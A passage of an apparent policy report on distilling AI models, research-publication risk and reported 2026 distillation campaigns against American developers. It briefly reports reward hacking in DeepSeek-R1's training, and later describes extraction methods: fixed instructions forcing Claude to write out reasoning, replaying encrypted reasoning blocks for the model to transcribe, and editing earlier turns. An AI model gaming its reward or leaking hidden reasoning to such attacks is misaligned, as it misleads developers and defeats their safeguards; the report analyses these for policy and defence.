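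Even a low success rate can yield enough traces for someone who can try many times. Suppose that each successful attempt yields one complete trace and that a distiller needs 1,000 of them, about the number that researchers have used to improve an already capable model. Collecting them would take about 1,900 attempts at a 54.0 percent success rate, about 110,000 at 0.9 percent, and 500,000 at 0.2 percent. Collecting 800,000 traces, as many samples as DeepSeek used for its student models, would take nearly 90 million attempts even at 0.9 percent. The defence therefore makes large-scale collection expensive and easier for staff who look for suspicious accounts to notice, but it gives less protection against a patient distiller who needs only a small set.

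These calculations assume that real attackers do no better than the ones in OpenAI's tests, but a new technique could raise the success rate again. In early July 2026, independent researchers obtained hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but could not repeat their attacks after the companies acknowledged their report, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. This is evidence that developers can fix a known weakness, but also that three leading companies had missed one. Older models can remain exposed after a newer one gets better defences. OpenAI said in November that it was still adding some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra.

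IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that Anthropic measured the effect of its defences on real distillers and said early evidence showed that the data they harvested fell by about 90 to 99 percent. This is more realistic than a laboratory test, but a company can count only the harvesting it detects, so a distiller who learned to avoid detection would look like one who had given up. IBTimes UK also cites unnamed sources who said that Anthropic's restrictions drove distillers to OpenAI. If so, Anthropic's defences partly moved the problem to OpenAI, which is an argument for rules that cover all leading developers at once.

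Academic researchers have tried altering traces, instead of hiding them, so that a student learns badly from them while the teacher's own answers stay good. Choraria, Savani and colleagues (2026) explain this approach and find gaps in the current versions. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports a strong effect with no loss in the teacher's performance. It also describes a hidden watermark that later reveals whether a student learned from the altered traces. Such a watermark could give a regulator or a court better evidence than a resemblance between two models' answers, though it cannot remove a skill the student has learned. These methods need testing against students whose makers know about them and clean the traces before training, since a defence that works only against careless distillers would fail against the most capable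 ones.

Hiding or altering traces also has a safety drawback. O'Shei objects that customers who run autonomous agents need to see the reasoning, because it often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Without it, a customer may discover a mistake only after the agent has deleted something. An accurate summary could preserve some of this oversight, but OpenAI's visible-output student learned from summaries too.

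### What customers still have to see

Developers can hide a model's reasoning, but they have to deliver the programs that customers pay for. OpenAI acknowledges that a student model trained on many harmless answers about coding and defensive security may learn skills that also apply to attacks. A filter that blocks dangerous requests does not prevent this, because the distiller never has to make one. Blocking the harmless requests would turn away the software companies that developers most want as customers.

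A distiller can also use the teacher as a judge. OpenAI notes that a model can learn from another's assessment of which answers are better and why. The student then produces its own reasoning, and the teacher only comments on the results, as it does for any customer who asks for a code review. DeepSeek's experiments with reinforcement learning show that a distiller may not need a teacher for problems whose answers a program can check.

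A distiller can obtain a model's outputs without any contact with its developer. Gudibande and colleagues collected the data for their broad imitation of ChatGPT from websites and chat groups where people had posted its answers. DeepSeek may have absorbed such answers unintentionally. Guo and colleagues say that they used no deliberately generated text to train R1's base model, but that some web pages they collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This is DeepSeek's own account of a disputed matter, but any developer that trains on the public web could plausibly absorb answers this way. Monitoring accounts cannot prevent this, because the people posting the answers may be ordinary customers.

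Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training at the Chinese company ByteDance, expects future models to do more of their thinking in a form people cannot read, which would make their traces odd and less useful for training other models. He made this prediction in December 2026 while explaining why ByteDance avoids distillation, according to IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏*. He said that adding several trillion tokens of good distilled data quickly makes a model much more capable, but leaves its developers unable to tell whether their own pre-training has improved. Unreadable reasoning would also remove the warning signs that O’Shei wants customers to see.

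Closed developers' defences also don't prevent distillation from open-weight models. Anyone who runs an open model can see its full traces and every probability it assigns, so they can use classic distillation as well as the text-based version. The best open models trail the frontier by a few months, so a small developer that cannot extract anything useful from a closed model could wait for an open one with the skill it wants and distil that instead.

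## How published research has spread capabilities

The inventor of a published method cannot withdraw access to it, whereas a model's owner can close the accounts of people who distil the model. In 2019 OpenAI published the method behind its language model GPT-2 but withheld the finished model, and in 2024 it sold access to o1 but kept the method secret. Outsiders roughly matched each model within about six months.

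### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 with a paper describing its design. It released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the larger versions and the training data. According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), OpenAI was concerned that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments. OpenAI released the second version in May, the third in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on November 5. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the release, explains that the gaps between versions left time to study the risks and benefits of increasingly large models.

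By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month two master's students at Brown University, with no experience of language modelling, released the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they rebuilt the unreleased training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington, and hardly changed its settings. One training run cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, and Google supplied the computing. Their model performed about as well as the original on most of the datasets they tried.

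OpenAI persuaded some other developers to hold back. Hugging Face and the team behind Grover also adopted staged releases. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that an independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced a replication and planned to publish it in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind after talking to people at the company. This restraint was voluntary, however, and the Brown students' release was enough to end the scarcity.

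The nine months produced some useful research. In a Cornell University survey, readers rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest model, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full version. Another partner showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. Work on defences made less progress. In August OpenAI estimated that a detector for generated text would probably need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate, but in November its own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's output.

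By November, OpenAI had reported no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused. This is weak evidence that the staged release prevented misuse, because a copy of the full model had been public since August and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. GPT-2 may simply not have been very dangerous. OpenAI called the process a test case for later, more powerful models.

A staged release also lets the developer control who studies the model early. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose these people, so that auditors who report something unflattering don't have to fear losing access. A staged release works only if the weights stay secret between stages. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according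 to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Almost anyone can now afford to repeat the experiment. gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, trained a model as capable as GPT-2 in three hours for about $73, compared with $43,000 in 2019. The cost fell about 2.5-fold a year over seven years, through both cheaper computing and better methods.

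### From o1 to R1

OpenAI disclosed much less about o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published with the model on September 12, said that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught o1 to reason in steps, but did not explain how. OpenAI also hid the raw reasoning from customers. Its stated reasons, quoted in *o1* (2024), a technical summary of the model, included user experience, "competitive advantage" and the chance to monitor the model's thinking. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping rivals from training on the reasoning.

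DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days later. In the company's own tests, it beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. DeepSeek published the weights and a detailed account of the method, which is surprisingly simple. The model makes 16 attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. Each attempt earns a reward *r* for a correct answer in the right format, and training compares it with the rest of the group:

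A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the reasoning in the correct attempts more likely and the rest less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. Nobody has to write examples of good reasoning, and the developer doesn't need a second model to estimate how well each attempt should do.

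*DeepSeek-R1* puts the cost of this stage at $294,000, based on 147,000 hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed $2 an hour. This excludes staff, earlier experiments on a smaller model, and the base model, which DeepSeek had separately costed at about $5.6 million. Because DeepSeek had also released the base model's weights, another laboratory could avoid that larger expense and follow the paper for the cheaper stage. The paper and the weights would each have been much less useful alone.

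DeepSeek may have learned something useful from the mere fact that o1 existed, since knowing that a project can succeed can strongly affect a company's decision to fund it. Suppose that a research project costs $5 million, would be worth $20 million if it succeeded, and seems to have a 20 percent chance of success. Its expected value is $4 million, less than its cost, so a cautious company would turn it down. If a rival's product raises the estimated chance to 60 percent, the expected value rises to $12 million. OpenAI had also told its rivals which broad approach to try.

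The 130 days are an imprecise measure of this effect. DeepSeek's researchers had published the core of their algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, so they were already working in this direction. Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the Financial Times it had seen evidence of distillation. DeepSeek disputes this. If OpenAI is right, part of the capability came from OpenAI's models rather than from rediscovery.

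Within days of DeepSeek publishing its R1 paper, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his colleagues reproduced its central result on a simple number game for about $30. Their demonstration used a small model and fell far short of copying R1. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, 2025). By July the other frontier companies had reasoning models too.

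Keeping o1's method secret seems to have affected who could match it more than how soon someone did. Two students were able to copy GPT-2 using a paper and another team's code. The first developer to publish an open rival to o1, however, was a company with its own frontier-scale base model and experienced researchers, and small groups followed only after it explained the method. These two cases are suggestive evidence at best.

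### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe propose judging decisions about publishing research by whether disclosure would do more to help people cause harm or to help others prevent it, leaving aside the research's wider benefits to science and the economy.

How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another anyway, and on whether they can use it. A paper may contain everything an attack needs, or it may be useless without money, equipment and skill. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the research but not to produce it. An original idea helps strong researchers who had narrowly missed it, code helps weaker ones, and model weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

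The same questions apply to defenders. It also matters whether the disclosure will bring more people to work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Computer security has a strong tradition of disclosure, and both OpenAI and its critics borrowed from it when they argued over GPT-2. Shevlane and Dafoe think disclosure suits software flaws because other people can often find the same flaw, a fix usually takes weeks, and automatic updates deliver it. They doubt that AI research shares these features. In one example, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The "flaw" was that people recognise one another by voice, which nobody can patch. A program might detect fake voices, but using it could mean monitoring everyone's calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. The defenders are also often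 large technology companies, which are the most likely to make the discovery on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good for security in a significant fraction of cases.

The argument about publishing research dates from a time when fake text and voices were the main worry. It is more mixed for cyberattacks, because software flaws can be fixed. But a method for training models to find flaws lets attackers keep finding new ones, and a hospital with old equipment may never install the fixes.

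One part of the framework is poorly suited to a rule on a single developer. Researchers often argue that publishing is harmless because someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument and have researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, which avoids the problem of many releases that each look harmless on their own. This is good advice for setting a norm, but a government whose rule binds only five companies needs to know whether a sixth will publish the same thing anyway.

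### The H5N1 papers

Virologists faced the same decision in 2011. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus, or part of it, so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed between people.

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. The board had no power to enforce this, and no one had a workable system for giving the missing details to the health officials who wanted them, for example to look for the same mutations in wild birds. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause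 lasted a year. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication. In March the board reviewed revised versions and voted in favour of publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* and *Science* published them in May and June.

The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court later set that ruling aside without deciding whether the requirement was lawful.

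Attempts to restrict the finding after the experiments were done delayed publication by months but suppressed nothing permanently. In March 2012 the American government made a more lasting change, which applied earlier in the research process. It told its agencies to review research they funded on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins if it involved any of seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit. This was mostly a capability-level rule, because it applied to those kinds of experiment in any funded laboratory, large or small. But it covered only government-funded research, and private companies pay for most frontier AI research.

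The table applies Shevlane and Dafoe's questions to three kinds of finding.

| | A flaw in a program | A method for training reasoning models | Mutations that help a virus spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could attackers find it alone? | Often | Large developers could, small groups probably not | Rarely, without a virology laboratory |
| What else would they need? | Sometimes very little | Chips and a capable base model | Specialised skills, materials and equipment |
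| Is there a defence? | A fix, usually within weeks | It depends on how people use the model | Monitoring, drugs and vaccines, some of which take months or longer |
| How does the defence reach people? | Automatic updates | No general way | Mass production and vaccination |

### Who gains from a better algorithm

A published paper may not help all its readers equally. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and found little sign that the gain depended on the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested these findings by training small models with and without the main improvements.

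They define the gain from a new method as a function f(C). If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new one needs only C / f(C). Most of the improvements they tested gave less than a twofold gain. Together, the improvements at small scale, including some they took from other studies, gave a combined gain of less than 100-fold.

Most of the missing progress came from replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a more demanding one. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold by extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023 and including a better rule for balancing model size against data. At very small scales, the gain over the decade might be only 20-fold, less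 than the gain from better chips. They concluded that new algorithms have benefited large developers more than small ones.

The estimate for large runs is a long extrapolation from small models. The largest had 29 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as GPT-2, and a small error in the measured trend would greatly change the estimate. The work also covers methods only up to 2023, before reasoning models. DeepSeek's results hint at a similar pattern for reasoning models, since reinforcement learning alone improved its full-sized model far more than one with 32 billion parameters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another explanation, that developers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their own runs kept getting larger. If so, researchers short of chips might find improvements that suit small runs.

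The result weakens the claim that papers spread capability, but less than it first appears to. A small developer with a fixed budget gets only a slightly better model from each new algorithm, so publication does little to help it catch up with the leaders. However, misuse depends on the compute needed to reach a particular dangerous capability, and that can still fall steeply. If a capability used to take 10²² FLOP and the gain at that level is 1,000-fold, it now takes 10¹⁹. An easier capability that took 10¹⁶ FLOP, with a gain of only 20-fold, now takes 5 × 10¹⁴. Published algorithms can therefore extend the leaders' advantage while bringing their older capabilities within reach of developers with moderate budgets, as Pilz and colleagues' model predicts.

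### Whether leading companies publish less

The largest American developers have become more secretive without any law requiring it. Google DeepMind introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, the Financial Times first reported in April 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of parameters, amount of data or length of training for several of their most resource-intensive models. Of the 95 most notable models of 2025, 80 were released without training code, according to Analytics Drift, a newsletter summarising Stanford's figures. Stanford's transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in one year, according to the same newsletter. The index also covers subjects such as how companies use data and monitor their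 products, so it only indirectly measures how many methods they publish.

A six-month embargo is longer than the two to four months by which open models trail on general tests, but it may have little effect if competitors discover the method independently in that time or hire someone who knows it. Fortune (2026) reports figures from Zeki, a company that tracks technical staff, on the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months. Of these, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers suggest that the publication rules may have driven some of these people away. If they are right, the embargo slowed the spread of knowledge through papers but increased its spread through hiring, mostly to other large companies.

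Some developers still publish their methods. DeepSeek published R1's method when OpenAI would not publish o1's, and according to the AI Index, China produces more AI publications than any other country. A rule that made American frontier companies publish less would mostly affect companies that have already stopped publishing their most valuable methods, and it would not cover the developers that still publish theirs.

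### Why rules on publication are difficult

American export controls generally do not apply to published, unclassified technology and software that anyone can freely obtain, though there are exceptions, including for some encryption software. A company might therefore need a licence to send a controlled method privately to a foreign laboratory, but could post the same method on a public website without one. The government could narrow the exclusion for published material, but a broad change would subject much of ordinary science to export controls.

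Restricting publication would also face a challenge under the First Amendment. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that block publication in advance. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily blocked *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A court might still accept a narrow restriction on, for example, a method for making a specific weapon, but a general training method with thousands of harmless uses would be much harder to suppress. Courts have not settled whether a model's weights count as speech.

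Ball and Ramakrishnan favour a duty to guard unpublished methods against theft. This raises fewer of these problems because anyone could still publish, but it therefore wouldn't stop methods from spreading when a company publishes them, as DeepSeek did.

Independent rediscovery limits what any of these rules could achieve. If several groups are close to the same result, suppressing one paper delays the result only until the next group finishes, and defenders can't use that time unless the first group warns them privately.

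Restricting publication would also deprive safety research of some evidence. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that when the researchers used a second model to reward helpful answers, the rewards kept rising while R1's results on programming problems got worse. This is "reward hacking", in which a model learns to satisfy the measure of success without doing the task well. Any developer of a reasoning model would want to know about this, but the finding appears in the same paper as the training method, so withholding the paper would hide both. Confidential review can also hide such findings for less defensible reasons. According to Fortune, DeepMind's new review process made it harder to publish work that could expose weaknesses in its products.

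The rule could instead cover only part of a publication. Shevlane and Dafoe note that researchers can release the main insight, detailed results, code, data, weights or easy-to-use tools separately, and can share some of them only with other scientists. A regulator might ask researchers to withhold the most directly usable parts of a dangerous result and publish the rest. But it would have to recognise the danger before the paper came out. DeepSeek's paper is about mathematics, science and ordinary programming, so a reviewer looking for research on weapons or hacking would have had little reason to stop it.

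## The distillation campaigns reported in 2026 and the controls that followed

A developer can keep its methods and weights secret, but it still has to sell its model's answers. In 2026, American developers and then the American government accused Chinese companies of collecting millions of these answers, often through false accounts, to train competing models. Most public information about these campaigns comes from the accusers.

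### Accusations from February to June

In February, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically. OpenAI also said the employees had hidden their access behind third-party routers, according to Just Security, which quotes the disclosure. The same month, Google complained about a single campaign that had sent over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, The Decoder reports.

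Anthropic followed on February 23 with much larger numbers. According to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services, which open large numbers of accounts and resell the access. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated requests from other customers. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers, and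 matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic caught it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The White House repeated the accusation on April 23 in a memo about "industrial-scale" campaigns, and the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as developers get better at detecting distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

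In late June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models, according to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). Anthropic later put the campaign at over 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. Alibaba's software added a fixed instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning before its answer, and Alibaba saved the results as training data for its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

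### Kimi K3 and the July campaign

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and claimed it was on par with Claude Fable 5, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*. Fable is the most capable model that Anthropic makes generally available. Within days, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable.

Kratsios also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which American rules bar from sale to Chinese companies, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports both claims and says Nvidia's chief executive thinks the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. Tom's Hardware reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, considered it "too early" to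 judge whether Moonshot had also copied OpenAI's models.

The administration supported open-weight models, so it did not want to condemn all distillation. Kratsios praised "legitimate" distillation that makes smaller, more efficient models, but objected to large-scale, covert distillation of proprietary technology (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). On this view, the offence is distilling a model without permission and concealing it, since the training technique is the same in both cases.

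OpenAI described a separate campaign about two months later. It began at a low volume on July 1 and peaked on July 24 and 25, when over 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests designed to extract hidden reasoning. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, reports that OpenAI found related prompts from more than 15,000 users and had stopped the activity by July 28. OpenAI attributed a core group of accounts to people associated with Moonshot, but could not say whether everyone involved was working together.

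One of the techniques exploited the way OpenAI's service handles a model's reasoning. OpenAI encrypts the reasoning and gives the encrypted block to the customer's software, which sends it back with the next request so that OpenAI does not have to store it. The operators copied a block from one conversation into another and asked the model there to decrypt and transcribe it. They did not have to break the encryption, because OpenAI's own system could read the block. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek used a similar technique on Claude.

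The July peak is evidence that people linked to Moonshot wanted OpenAI's reasoning traces, but it has little bearing on K3, which was already public. OpenAI gave no success rate for the 16,000 requests, as Tom's Hardware notes. If 1 percent worked, the operators got 160 traces, and if half worked, they got 8,000. Only the larger number exceeds the roughly 1,000 examples that researchers have used to improve an already capable model.

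### The agencies' advisory and Anthropic's September figures

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that being aware of the campaigns is a much weaker charge than directing them.

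The agencies said that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, for Kimi K2 and K3, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026. The agencies also argued that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the true cost of its distilled data.

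Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, gives counts for five companies. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
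| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The counts add up to about 190 million. They cover periods of very different lengths, so they are a poor guide to which company relied most on Claude. DeepSeek's count covers only two weeks, but its daily average was more than three times Moonshot's.

Not every exchange became training data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the replies as Kimi's. Anthropic says Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean reasoning traces it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude for help with its research and internal software, which could speed up its work without any distillation.

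Other companies got Claude's outputs less directly. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts from data vendors, who had recorded people's conversations with Claude through other services. MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, and Anthropic infers that it did so to harvest customers' conversations.

### Denials and counter-accusations

A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the agencies' advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the allegations to contain Chinese developers.

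Critics reply that American companies do much the same. Thinking Machines reportedly used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. American developers also face lawsuits from authors, artists and media organisations over their training data.

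These examples make it hard to argue that training on another company's model is always theft, but they differ in how the company got the outputs. Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines needed no false accounts to run it. Musk's admission is a closer parallel to the Chinese campaigns because OpenAI's models are closed. If Anthropic's account is right, those campaigns used stolen payment cards and access keys, which would be fraud whatever the buyer did with the outputs. Lichtenberg (2026) describes the broader dispute as being about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins.

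A student model distilled with permission from the teacher model's developer could be just as dangerous as one distilled without it, so for public safety, permission matters less than whether the student acquires a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards.

### What the accusers can know

A developer can see what an account asked, when, from which address and how the customer paid. If thousands of accounts send variations of the same prompt around the clock and share payment details, the developer can be fairly confident that one organisation controls them. Anthropic says it also saw some of the distillers' own engineering, including SenseTime's use of Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. This is better evidence that the outputs went into training than the number of requests alone.

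A developer cannot tell from account data how much distillation improved the student model. It does not know how many answers the distilling company discarded, what other data that company used, or how good the student would have been without the distilled data. The best test, which only Moonshot could run, would be to train two otherwise identical versions of K3, one with the distilled data and one without.

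The public evidence therefore does not establish where K3's ability came from. Moonshot may have both distilled Fable and improved its own architecture, so proof of distillation would not entirely refute Moonshot's explanation. Access to GB300 chips, Kratsios's other accusation, is a third possible cause, because the chips could have allowed Moonshot to train a better model without copying anyone. K3 still trailed the best closed models in the joint British and American assessment, despite Moonshot's claim of parity.

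The accounts of Fable's role also differ. The agencies said that Moonshot had extracted "significant" data from Fable for K3. But Anthropic, which makes Fable, said that the campaigns it had attributed with high confidence since February targeted its Opus models, and that only one distillation case involved Fable or a model in its more powerful Mythos class. The attempt on Fable that Anthropic describes was by Z.ai, which gave up. The agencies may have had evidence from elsewhere, such as cloud companies that resell Claude. Until someone explains the difference, the claim that Fable contributed much to K3 has weaker support than the claim that Moonshot distilled American models on a large scale.

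Anthropic and OpenAI also gain commercially if governments restrict cheaper Chinese competitors. Anthropic has long supported export controls on chips, and it used its February accusations to argue that rapid Chinese progress is not evidence that those controls have failed. The American government has its own rivalry with China. These interests are a reason for more caution about claims that go beyond the fraudulent accounts, such as those about how much distillation contributed to Chinese models. They don't make the counts false, and a company would want to investigate fraudulent accounts even if it had no view on export controls.

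The agencies' support for the companies' attributions adds less evidence if the agencies relied on the same account data. An independent auditor with access to the request logs could check the attributions without making customers' conversations public.

### How much text the campaigns collected

Anthropic counted exchanges, not tokens, so any estimate of the amount of text depends on the length of a typical reply. A short answer might take 1,000 tokens and a long reasoning trace 10,000, which is slightly more than DeepSeek's R1 averaged on contest mathematics. The estimated total can be compared with an assumed pretraining set of 15 trillion tokens, close to the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model.

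| Company | Text at 1,000 tokens per exchange | Text at 10,000 tokens per exchange | Share of the pretraining set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 billion | 1.5 trillion | 1% to 10% |
| Moonshot | 23 billion | 230 billion | 0.15% to 1.5% |
| DeepSeek | 12 billion | 121 billion | 0.08% to 0.8% |
| Z.ai | 3.4 billion | 34 billion | 0.02% to 0.2% |
| Xiaomi | 0.4 billion | 4 billion | 0.003% to 0.03% |

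The low estimate for Z.ai agrees with the agencies' "billions of tokens", although their figure also includes text from OpenAI's models. The high estimates are probably too high, since they treat every exchange as a full reasoning trace. But the counts leave out transcripts that companies bought, and most cover only a few weeks or months.

Except perhaps for Alibaba's, these amounts are far too small to replace ordinary pretraining, but they are very large for fine-tuning. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples to turn smaller open models into strong reasoners, and Moonshot's 23 million exchanges are almost 30 times as many. Even Xiaomi's count is half the number DeepSeek used. The campaigns could therefore have contributed a great deal to how these companies' models reason and use tools while supplying very little of their training text.

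Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It also says a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures for these experiments, so outsiders cannot judge the size of the gains.

### Tighter defences

The companies responded mainly by making their models harder to copy. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its internal reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training. It also requires some customers whose activity looks suspicious to prove their identity. With Fable 5.1, it stopped new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which distillers had done to make Claude reveal its reasoning. OpenAI stopped users from replaying each other's encrypted reasoning, strengthened its checks on new accounts,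 and shared its findings with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. According to Semafor, Brockman said solving the problem was ultimately "a technical question".

The security agencies recommended stronger measures for companies that suspect distillation, such as giving less detailed reasoning, varying answers or sending the customer to a weaker model without saying so. The Next Web objects that companies would secretly be giving worse service to people they only suspect, and that innocent customers would have no way to find out. The consequences could be serious for a hospital or software company that relied on the answers. Asking a suspected customer for identification is also inconvenient, but the customer knows about it and can respond.

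None of these measures stops third parties from recording legitimate customers' conversations and selling the transcripts.

### The rule on overseas computing power

The American government already restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in another country. Under a Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, data centres outside the United States need a licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing remotely to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The threshold is roughly equal to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story from November 26.

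The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies. Operators that were already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. Voice of America reports that guidance issued on December 1 gives some of them until February 17, 2027, and that officials will decide case by case.

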